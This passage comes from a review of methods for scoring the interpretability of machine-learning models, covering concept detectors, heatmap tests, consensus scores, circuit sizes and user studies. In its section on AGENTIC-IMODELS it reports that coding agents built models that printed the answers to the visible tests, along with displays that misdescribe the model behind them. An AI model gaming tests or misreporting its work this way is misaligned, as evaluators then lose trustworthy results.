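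The survey by Li and colleagues describes the procedure differently from the original paper. It says that Network Dissection is based on CAM (class activation mapping), which combines a network's last response maps into a heatmap for one class. Bau and colleagues use the maps of single units, from any convolutional layer, without reference to a class. The survey also describes the IoU as a mean. If that means an average over images, the unit in the example would score about 0.23 and pass easily. Finally, the survey scores a network by the number of matching units and their ratio, while the original counts distinct concepts.

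A researcher must first establish that the explanation method is trustworthy, but Network Dissection, unlike CAM, doesn't explain any particular decision. The researcher should instead check whether each unit's label is right and whether the unit affects the output. A unit could match "lamp" perfectly and add to the score even if it had no effect on the later layers. Bau and colleagues investigated the causal role of units in a 2020 follow-up.

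### What raises the count

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of four networks. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, added DenseNet, which came second. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects. Both papers suggest that this is because a scene contains several objects, so detecting them helps the network.

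The list of concepts may also have favoured the scene networks, because part of Broden comes from a dataset of labelled scenes. A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden adds nothing to the score, as both papers acknowledge. ImageNet has many dog-breed classes, so a network trained on it could have breed detectors that Broden has no labels for.

The number of units also affects the comparison. ResNet-152 has 2,048 in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. They prefer the undivided count because it better reflects how many different concepts a network covers. Bau and colleagues tripled the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, after removing the layers above it. Many more detectors emerged, while accuracy fell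 by only 0.5 percentage points. A further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. The number of units therefore probably explains only part of ResNet's lead. The wider AlexNet is probably not easier to understand, since a reader has three times as many units to study.

In the most informative experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 responses in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. This mixing is a rotation, so the next layer can reverse it exactly and the network gives the same output for every image. But the number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated responses and reached almost the same accuracy, 51.7 and 51.9 per cent. In another comparison, adding batch normalisation, a common way to speed up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors but raised accuracy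 slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure interpretability separately from accuracy.

The original and rotated networks produce the same outputs, so a person would predict both equally well, and LIME and the gradient map would explain both in the same way. The networks differ only in how easily a person can name their individual units, which is what the count measures. Such ease of naming matters to someone who wants to inspect a network's parts, but it is only one aspect of how well a person can understand or predict the model.

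### The Pointing Game as a test of methods and of models

In the Pointing Game, the experimenter names an object that appears in an image, such as a dog, and computes a heatmap for that class. The map scores a hit if its highest point lies on a dog or within 15 pixels of one. The final score is the share of hits in each category, averaged over the categories. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game to test a new explanation method, Excitation Backprop, which passes a class's score back through the network as probabilities, using only connections with positive weights. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not a dog" from the map for "dog".

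The survey by Li and colleagues lists the Pointing Game among the tests of models, but Zhang and colleagues designed it to compare methods, and they applied several methods to the same three networks. The experimenter supplies the correct label, so the game doesn't test whether the network would have classified the image correctly. Zhang and colleagues say it therefore compares only how selectively the maps point to an object. Their results can also be used to compare the networks, as these COCO scores show.

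| Method | CNN-S | VGG16 | GoogLeNet | Networks, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always point at the centre | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% | – |
| Gradient | 38.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% | GoogLeNet, CNN-S, VGG16 |
| Deconvolution | 36.4% | 38.6% | 35.7% | VGG16, CNN-S, GoogLeNet |
| Excitation Backprop | 35.0% | 39.5% | 43.6% | GoogLeNet, VGG16, CNN-S |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 43.0% | 49.6% | 53.8% | GoogLeNet, VGG16, CNN-S |

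The contrastive version scores highest in every column, where the network is fixed and the methods vary. The order of the networks along a row depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues write that GoogLeNet gave the best localisation for different methods, but with deconvolution, an older way of tracing responses back to pixels, it came last on COCO and was not first on their other dataset. They also computed their own method's maps from a different layer in each network, so the method isn't entirely fixed even within a single row. Using the game to rank models would require knowing that the heatmaps are equally faithful for all the networks, which the game can't show.

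The scores also depend heavily on the photographs. On the PASCAL VOC07 dataset, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent, while layer-wise relevance propagation on CNN-S scored 68.1 per cent. On a harder subset, where the images had smaller objects and at least one other kind of object, pointing at the centre scored 42.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same kind of result differently in two of their examples. In one, the network's attention for a sink falls on the tap because taps and sinks usually appear together, and they present this as a failure. In the other, the map for the label "father" concentrates on a child, and they take this as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with children. If the classifier recognises sinks by their taps, the first map is just as informative as the second. Covering the tap and checking whether the output changes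 would help to test this. Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted maps that locate objects, and human labels are a suitable reference for that.

Even for locating objects, which version does better depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues also drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with a labelled box around the main object in ImageNet photographs. The contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0 per cent, against 38.7 per cent for the ordinary version on the same network. The contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps when a single point has to fall on the object but not when a box has to cover it.

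### Agreement with a committee of networks

Labelling regions by hand takes a lot of work. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) replace the human labels with a consensus from a committee of trained networks. They explain each network's decision on an image with LIME or SmoothGrad, then average the explanations to get the consensus. Each network's score is the similarity between its own explanation and the consensus, averaged over all images.

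For LIME, let $L_{ik}$ be the weight that network $i$'s explanation gives to patch $k$, and let $m$ be the number of networks. The consensus $c$ and the score $s_i$ on one image are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_{ik}^2}{\lVert L_i\rVert}, \qquad s_i = \frac{L_i \cdot c}{\lVert L_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

For SmoothGrad, each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the maps are averaged. The similarity between two maps decreases as the distance between them increases.

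The LIME formula squares each weight, which removes its sign, so a patch that counts against the class raises the consensus as much as one that counts for it. Suppose every network gives two patches the weights $(1, -1)$. The consensus is then proportional to $(1, 1)$, and every network scores 0 although they all agree perfectly. This matters only for images in which some patches count strongly against the class.

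The committee for ImageNet had 81 networks, and the one for bird photographs had 85. Li and colleagues compared the scores of five of the ImageNet networks with the Network Dissection ranking and with the results of a user study. In the study, users saw heatmaps from two unnamed networks for the same image and chose the heatmap that better revealed the model's reasoning.

| Network | Network Dissection (rank) | Users' score | Consensus with LIME | Consensus with SmoothGrad |
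|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 1.715 | 0.849 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 1.625 | 0.846 | 0.037 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 1.585 | 0.821 | 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 1.170 | 0.734 | 0.026 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 0.840 | 0.594 | 0.021 |

The rankings agree except for the top two networks, whose consensus scores are almost equal. But the comparison covers only five networks, and their order also roughly follows when they came out, from AlexNet in 2012 to DenseNet in 2016. Many properties that changed over those years would produce a similar ranking. The users' scores aren't independent evidence either, because the users judged the same kind of heatmap that the consensus score uses. They had no other information about how the networks worked, so they could judge only which heatmap seemed more plausible.

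Li and colleagues write that the consensus scores "do not directly estimate the model interpretability" and call the correlation with the other measures "coincidental". But they also say that the user study confirms the method can approximate interpretability. Their survey lists Consensus, without that caveat, as a way to evaluate a model's interpretability.

The rotated AlexNet has the same outputs as the original for every image, so it would get the same consensus score, apart from random variation in LIME and SmoothGrad. But by Network Dissection, it has 80 per cent fewer detectors. The consensus score and Network Dissection therefore can't be measuring the same property, even if they rank five well-known networks in nearly the same order.

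### Whether Consensus measures accuracy

The correlation between consensus scores and accuracy on ImageNet was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad. On the bird dataset it was 0.91 and 0.88. Squaring the ImageNet correlations shows that a linear fit to the consensus score accounts for 60 to 65 per cent of the variance in accuracy between networks. The score would therefore be a fairly good guide to accuracy, though accuracy is easy to measure directly.

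A likely reason is that accurate networks tend to rely on the object. The photographs mostly contain one main object, and on the bird images the consensus matched hand-drawn outlines better than any single network's explanation did. Networks whose explanations matched the outlines better also tended to have higher consensus scores, with correlations of 0.89 for LIME and 0.91 for SmoothGrad. On photographs like these, Consensus in effect estimates how well a network's explanations overlap with human-labeled outlines, without needing the labels.

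Among the 16 ResNet models in the ImageNet committee, however, Li and colleagues found no positive correlation between accuracy and the consensus score. ResNet-18, which was 71.5 per cent accurate, scored 0.816 with LIME, while a 200-layer version that was 79.3 per cent accurate scored only 0.790. Much of the overall correlation seems to come from weak networks such as AlexNet, which have low values on both measures. Among good networks, the score measures how typical a network's explanations are, and typical explanations do not necessarily make a network easier to understand. For example, if most of a committee recognised gazelles by the grass, a network that used the animal would get a low score.

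The choice of committee mattered little in Li and colleagues' tests. They combined the 16 ResNets with 20 random selections of other networks, and the ResNets' new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. But all the committees came from the same pool of well-known, high-performing networks, a bias they acknowledge. They consider LIME and SmoothGrad trustworthy here because both lead to the same conclusions, but both methods could be wrong about the networks in ways that still produce similar overall rankings.

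A fairer test of whether the score tracks interpretability would compare networks of equal accuracy and ask people to predict their outputs. The networks in the batch normalisation experiment had nearly equal accuracy, differing by only half a percentage point.

### Comparing mistakes instead of explanations

Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, showed people and models images unlike ordinary training photographs. They recorded 85,120 answers from 90 participants on 17 datasets. The best models outperformed people on most of the datasets, but models and people still made mistakes on different images.

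The measure behind the second finding is *error consistency*. Two observers who are both usually right will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure removes the agreement one would expect from their accuracies alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, and $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose a person and a model each misclassify 20 of 100 images, including 8 that both get wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 4. They are both right on 68 images and both wrong on 8, so $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is 0.76, while $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is 0.68. This gives a $\kappa$ of 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

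*LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, so the example is realistic. Geirhos and colleagues found that consistency with people often improved when the training set was 10 to 1,000 times larger.

Such values are too uncertain to rank individual models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated published results with confidence intervals and found that each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The results still showed that people were more consistent with one another than models were with people.

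Error consistency has an advantage over Consensus because it corrects for accuracy from the start. But it probably doesn't measure interpretability. Part of the definition of model interpretability is that people can predict the model, and nobody in this comparison tries to. If a model makes the same mistakes as people, a person might predict its answer by asking what they would say themselves. But a model can also be predictable when its mistakes are nothing like a person's. For example, a model that called every red object a fire engine would be easy to predict after a few examples. Also, $\kappa$ records only whether both observers were wrong. If a person mistakes an elephant for a bear and the model mistakes it for a bottle, that counts as agreement.

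Human-like behaviour is even weaker evidence that a person can understand how the model works. Two people make similar mistakes, but neither can explain how the other's visual system recognises an elephant. These tests seem to measure similarity to human behaviour, which may help people predict what a model will do in some situations. That seems more accurate than the description Li and colleagues give in their survey, that the tests show interpretability "in a general way".

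### Human labels can't show that an explanation is wrong

Researchers have also judged explanation methods for text against human labels. For the review phrase "used to be my favorite", one group preferred their own method because only its heatmap marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. Others compare attributions with the SST-2 dataset's word-level labels, which range from very negative to very positive. Ju and colleagues call judging explanations this way the first of their logic traps, because a model may not reach its decision the way a person would.

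They demonstrate it with RACE, a dataset of reading comprehension tests in which each item has a document, a question and several possible answers. They trained a BERT-based model that reached 65.7 per cent accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer on 64.0 per cent of the items. It kept 68.4 per cent of its correct answers and 55.4 per cent of its wrong ones. For most of the unchanged answers, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

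From these figures, the model answered correctly both with and without the question on about 45 per cent of all items (0.657 × 0.684). A person asked to highlight the important words would almost certainly include some from the question. An explanation that gave the question little weight would score badly against those highlights, even if it described the model correctly. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Ju and colleagues conclude against using human labels to score methods, because disagreement with the labels can't show that an explanation is unfaithful.

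They concede that agreement with human labels may be some evidence that an explanation reflects the model. Many attribution methods receive no human labels, so if their output resembles what people marked, the resemblance may come from the model. This inference is reasonable only if the method couldn't have produced the same output without the model. Guided backpropagation can outline an object by responding to edges, and a list of positive and negative words would match many of the labels in SST-2.

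The RACE experiment shows that the model often doesn't need the question, but the model may still use the question when it is there. The document and the possible answers may make up for a missing question, as $x_2$ did for $x_1$ in the small model $0.8\max(x_1,x_2) + 0.2x_3$. An empty question is also an unusual input for a model that always had one in training. A stronger test would replace the question with another about the same document that has a different correct answer among the options. If the model kept its old answer, that would be good evidence that it was ignoring the question and that a heatmap giving the question little weight was accurate.

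## Comparing models by size, sparsity and what a reader can work out from them

Researchers can also score a model directly, without a heatmap or human labels. They can count its parts, assess how hard it is to answer questions about its decisions, or check how much a reader can predict from its written form. Some of these measures replace the explanation method $E$ in $S(E, f, D, R)$ with another procedure chosen by the experimenter. The others seem to need neither, which would remove the risk that a faulty explanation method distorts the score.

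### Counting parts

The simplest measures count the non-zero coefficients of a linear model, the nodes of a decision tree or the if-then rules of a rule set. These counts are exact and take almost no computation. Using them to compare interpretability assumes that people can follow a smaller model more easily, which only experiments with people can test.

Comparing models by size has a clear meaning within one family, where the same thing is counted in each model, but not between families. For example, a linear model that adds up ten yes-or-no features has ten coefficients. A decision tree that computes the same sum has to test all ten features on every path, so it needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves, about a hundred times the number of coefficients. To work out a single prediction, though, a reader answers ten questions with the tree or adds at most ten numbers with the linear model, so the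 effort is about the same.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They accept sparsity in linear models and size in trees as stand-ins for interpretability. But they consider interpretability "not directly comparable across heterogeneous model classes", so they compare the methods mainly on predictive performance. Some of the methods have nothing obvious to count. For example, $k$-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar stored training examples and has no coefficients, nodes or rules.

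Billa and colleagues also sort the methods by Lipton's three senses of transparency. They class decision trees and short formulas as simulatable, linear and additive models as decomposable, and $k$-nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. Anyone combining these into a single ranking would have to decide how much weight to give each sense.

### Composite scores for rules

Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, make such a decision for models that consist of rules. Their *Rule Understandability Score* (RUS) is

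$$\mathrm{RUS} = \tfrac{1}{3}S + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - R_{\text{count}}) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - R_{\text{length}})$$

where $S$ is the overlap between the rule sets from repeated training runs, $R_{\text{count}}$ is the number of rules and $R_{\text{length}}$ is the average number of conditions per rule. The last two are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. SR4-Fit is their own method, which extracts rules from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that predict jointly) and keeps a small selection. These are some of their results for predicting US House elections, where F1 is a measure of accuracy.

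| Model | F1, classification | RUS, classification | RUS, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR4-Fit | 0.915 | 0.699 | 0.936 |
| RuleFit (an older method of the same kind) | 0.887 | 0.629 | 0.910 |
| Random forest | 0.944 | 0.489 | 0.080 |
| Single decision tree | 0.911 | 0.251 | 0.595 |

In classification, the random forest scores almost twice as high as the single decision tree. That is hard to accept as a measure of how easy the models are to understand, since a reader of the forest has many trees to study. Both models score close to zero on stability. The forest's rules are short, with about two conditions each, and under equal weights this makes up for their very large number. If the score depended only on rule count, the tree would come first whenever the data included earlier party vote shares, since it then had the fewest rules of the four models.

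The rescaling also makes a model's score depend on its competitors, because it sets the lowest value in the comparison to 0 and the highest to 1. If three models have 10, 50 and 9,000 rules, the second gets 0.996 for compactness. Without the largest model in the comparison, the second gets 0, although it has not changed. Murali Krishnan and Hougen attribute the higher scores of SR4-Fit and RuleFit in regression to the forest's weaker results there.

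The stability term doesn't describe the finished model. If two training runs produce different trees, the difference doesn't make either tree harder to read. Instability is a good reason to doubt that either tree has found the right pattern in the data, but that is a separate issue from readability.

Murali Krishnan and Hougen also propose an *Enhanced Interpretability Score*, which gives a quarter of its weight to predictive performance. An increase in accuracy alone therefore makes a model count as more interpretable. RUS leaves accuracy out, so they can plot RUS against accuracy. Neither formula includes human judgement, and the link between a high score and easier understanding is an assumption.

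### How hard it is to answer questions about a decision

A more principled way to compare families of models is to choose questions a reader might ask about a model and compare how much computation it takes to answer them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They define one family of models as more interpretable than another *with respect to a given question* if that question belongs to a lower computational complexity class for the first family than for the second.

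One question is how few features would have to change to reverse a decision. For a refused loan, the answer might be two changes to the application. If the model is a decision tree with yes-or-no features, a program can go through every leaf that gives the opposite decision, count how many features would have to change to reach it, and return the smallest count. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree.

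For neural networks, the question is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The question is hard because a network can compute any logical formula. Suppose a network outputs "yes" exactly when a formula is true, and outputs "no" on some input. Asking whether any number of changes to that input would reverse the output is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true at all, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

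How the other families rank depends on the question. The table shows three of the questions. Its linear models output "yes" when a weighted sum passes a threshold.

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of feature values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Believed harder than NP-complete |
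| If only some feature values are fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

Neural networks never do better than trees or linear models, which agrees with common opinion. But trees do worse than linear models on the second question and better on the third, so Barceló and colleagues draw no general conclusion about which of the two is more interpretable. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the approach to questions about the whole model, and here linear models are not always easy to explain. For example, finding which features can ever affect a decision is easy for trees but hard for linear models, because a feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the sum to just below the threshold, and there may be a huge number of combinations to check.

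This approach has explicit assumptions and proven results. However, the proofs are about algorithms, and applying them to people is a further assumption. They also describe the worst case for a whole class as a function of model size, so they are consistent with Lipton's point that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree may also need to be far larger than a network that computes the same function, as in the example with 1,024 leaves. The classification therefore does little to help someone choose between two particular models.

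### Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

A reader learns very little from the total number of weights in a language model, because any one behaviour may depend on only a few of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) count the parts that a model needs for a particular task. They call this set a *circuit*.

They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 survived, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To measure a circuit, they proceed as follows:

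1. They treat the network as a graph. The *nodes* are neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the vector that runs through the network. An *edge* is a non-zero weight between two nodes.
2. They give each node a switch. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data.
3. They train the switches to keep both the error on the task and the number of active nodes low.
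4. They look for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target error on the task, and count its edges.

A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes across the tasks. The main comparison used a sparse model and an ordinary dense model with about the same loss on the training distribution, and required the circuits from both to reach the same task error. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The comparison doesn't control for computation, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability.

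The pruning procedure takes the role of $E$ here. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a simpler method that keeps the nodes with the highest gradient attributions, the circuits were much larger at every target error. Any measured size is an upper limit, because a better procedure might find a smaller circuit. If pruning works less well on dense models, it accounts for part of the 16-fold difference. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning the pruning settings separately for each model and task.

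Another part of the difference may come from removing nodes but counting edges. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense network has 100 edges between them, and a network where only one in ten weights is non-zero has about 10. Many of the 100 might be irrelevant to the task, but the procedure can't remove an edge without removing a node. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

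The results also depend on how nodes are switched off. In early experiments, each switched-off node took its value from a paired prompt instead of its average value. This made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were incomplete. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test could not detect whether a circuit lacked the part that copies the name. A circuit can therefore be smaller because it is missing a part the task needs.

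Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied three circuits by hand to see whether they could understand them. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string.

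Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one or two brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is the study's best evidence that a person understood a circuit. But only the researchers themselves made the prediction, and they didn't try to do the same with circuits extracted from a dense model, so nobody has shown that a circuit 16 times smaller is easier for a person to understand, or by how much.

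The bracket circuit also shows that size can be misleading. After simplification by hand, it has only 4 edges, fewer than the string circuit, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace without already knowing the task. They are more hopeful about tracing the string circuit, which has 41 such connections.

Another test replaced every node in a circuit with one that can take only two values, on the assumption that an on-off signal is easier to explain than one whose strength matters. With the total number of parameters fixed, circuits generally survived this replacement better in less sparse models. Sparsity therefore worsens results on this measure, though it improves them on another.

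### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do for a chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a single weight has a simple role across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and show these to a language model, which writes short programs meant to pick out such places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

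The test of a program removes the weight everywhere except at the places the program picks. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.010, but leaving it active at those places limits the rise to 0.002. The program then *recovers* 80 per cent of the effect. A second test removes the weight only at the picked places. If the loss now rises by 0.009, the other places recover only 10 per cent. The program's score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second, which here is 0.8. A weight passes if its best program scores at least 0.75 and picks no more than half of all places, a limit that rules out a program that picks every place.

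| Model | Passes on the text used to write the program | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture and stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

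These are shares of the non-zero weights in a sample from one type of layer. The abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, a range that matches none of the three columns. The two story models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. On the strictest test, the ratio is about six to one, but around 90 per cent of the sparse model's non-zero weights have no reliable description.

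The low rates for dense models apply only to descriptions of single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that these are probably the wrong parts to describe in a dense network, whose functions may be spread over combinations of weights. In the rotated AlexNet, mixing the units likewise destroyed most of the concept detectors without changing any output. The score measures how easily someone can describe a network's parts as they are stored. It covers only *when* a weight matters, so a reader can learn that a weight is active after quotation marks without learning what it contributes there. The descriptions are short enough for people to read, but a language model writes them and a program checks them, so the test doesn't establish that they help anyone.

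### What a language model can work out from a printout

The last measure comes closest to the definition of interpretability as being able to predict a model, but it tests a machine reader instead of a person. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number from a table of features. Each model can print a text description of itself, such as an equation or a list of a tree's branches. A language model, usually GPT-4o, answers questions about the model from this text alone, and the *agent interpretability score* is the share it answers correctly.

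For each test, Singh and colleagues generate data from a known rule, such as $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, fit the model to the data and print the fitted model as text. The 200 tests are of six kinds, including ones that ask for the most important feature, the prediction for a given input, or the value a feature would need for the prediction to reach a target. In one example, GPT-4o read the equation of a linear model and answered three questions correctly but failed the one about reaching a target, although the equation contained all the information it needed. The score therefore depends on how easily the reader can use the text as well as on the information in it.

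They then had coding agents invent new kinds of model that would do well on both accuracy and this score. The agents could see 43 of the tests, and the other 157 were held back. Some of the new models simply printed the answers to the 43 visible tests, which showed up as much lower scores on the held-back tests. The rest scored similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.65. On the held-back tests, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and TabPFN, a neural network and the most accurate existing method, scored 0.17. A new model called HingeEBM scored 0.71 and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN.

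The ranking of models stayed mostly the same when another LLM replaced GPT-4o as the reader, with correlations of 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Individual scores could still change a lot. The score for gradient-boosted trees, a large collection of trees in which each corrects the errors of earlier ones, fell from 0.53 to 0.15 with GPT-5.4. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

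A better printout can raise the score without any change to the model, and HingeEBM shows how far this can go. It makes predictions in two stages. The first fits a bent line to each feature, and the second adds corrections from a more complex model. The printout leaves out the second stage altogether and reduces each bent line to a single slope. It even carries the heading "Ridge Regression", the name of a simpler method. Singh and colleagues fitted it to data in which the feature $x_2$ had a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. The printed equation was

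$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

For $x_0 = x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -2$, the printed equation gives about −3.2, while the rule that generated the data gives −0.6. The hidden second stage is meant to capture such bends, so the model's prediction should be much closer to −0.6, and a reader who trusted the printout would be badly wrong about the model. HingeEBM can still score well because many questions concern simple data or inputs where the equation is accurate. Some tests also take their correct answer from the rule that generated the data, so a printout that describes the data well can pass even where it is a poor description of the model.

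As with HingeEBM, the agents designed the display separately from the predictor in eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues single out. The one with the highest score, 0.80, uses gradient-boosted trees to predict batches of rows and prints a short formula fitted to imitate the trees. Its accuracy therefore comes from the trees and its interpretability from the formula. In such cases the printout is a post-hoc explanation, much like LIME's small linear model, and the score tests the explanation and the model together. Some displays are more careful. SmartAdditive, for example, prints a single slope only for features whose curve is close to a straight line and a table of values for the rest, which makes the text easier to use without hiding where the curves bend. To find out how much of a score comes from the printout, an experimenter could keep the predictor fixed, vary only the text,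 and grade every answer against the predictor's own output.

Singh and colleagues showed that the new models are useful to machines. They gave ten of the models to four AI agents that analyse data. The agents' analyses of 13 datasets improved by 8 to 73 per cent on average, as graded by GPT-4o against analyses by human experts. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the score reflects what people can understand. A language model may follow a twenty-term equation that a person would give up on. It may also miss something in a table of numbers that a person would quickly see in a plotted curve.

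## Experiments with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is. *Application-grounded* evaluation has the intended users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that anyone can take part. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree. They consider a proxy most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated it.

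An experimenter can test either explanation methods or models at each level.

| Level | Testing methods (same model) | Testing models (same method) |
|---|---|---|
| Real task, intended users | Doctors diagnose with one model and different kinds of explanation | Doctors diagnose with different models, all explained in the same way |
| Simplified task, any people | Volunteers predict one model's outputs after seeing heatmaps from different methods | Volunteers predict the outputs of different models |
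| No people | Deletion curves | Counts of coefficients or concept detectors |

At the top level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a method's explanations with ones people have written, to see how much a good explanation could help. Such studies take a lot of experts' time. The experiments below all belong to the middle level.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *forward simulation*, a participant sees an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. The score is the share of predictions that match the model.

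Participants may score highly even when the explanations don't help them. Suppose a classifier names the animal correctly in 90 of 100 photographs. A participant who ignores the explanation and names the animal will match the classifier on those 90, so people could score 90 per cent even with a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. Experimenters can detect this problem with a control group that sees no explanations, which will also score about 90 per cent. They can also choose test photographs so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, which reduces the score for naming the animal to 50 per cent.

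An explanation can also reveal the answer. LIME's weights roughly add up to the model's output, so a participant who sees them during the test may only need to add them up. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested a program in place of people and gave it the explanation of every test item. With LIME, the program reached 100 per cent accuracy after 100 training examples, against 85.7 per cent without explanations. It may have learned little more than how to read the prediction off the explanation. Experimenters can avoid this by showing explanations only while participants learn about the model, before the test.

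Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used all of these precautions to compare six kinds of heatmap. They recruited 1,150 online crowd workers and tested each on a single condition. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations, and went through this cycle three times. For each cycle, $\psi^{(K)}$ stands for a participant who has studied $K$ images with explanations and $\psi^{(0)}$ for one who has studied the same images without them. The method's *utility* is the ratio of their accuracies:

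$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Another control group saw heatmaps that mark visually striking regions without using the model. This tests whether any heatmap would help, for instance by making people pay more attention.

The table gives the average over the three cycles for each task. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to separate by shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. An asterisk marks a significant gain over the group without explanations.

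| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image in turn) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

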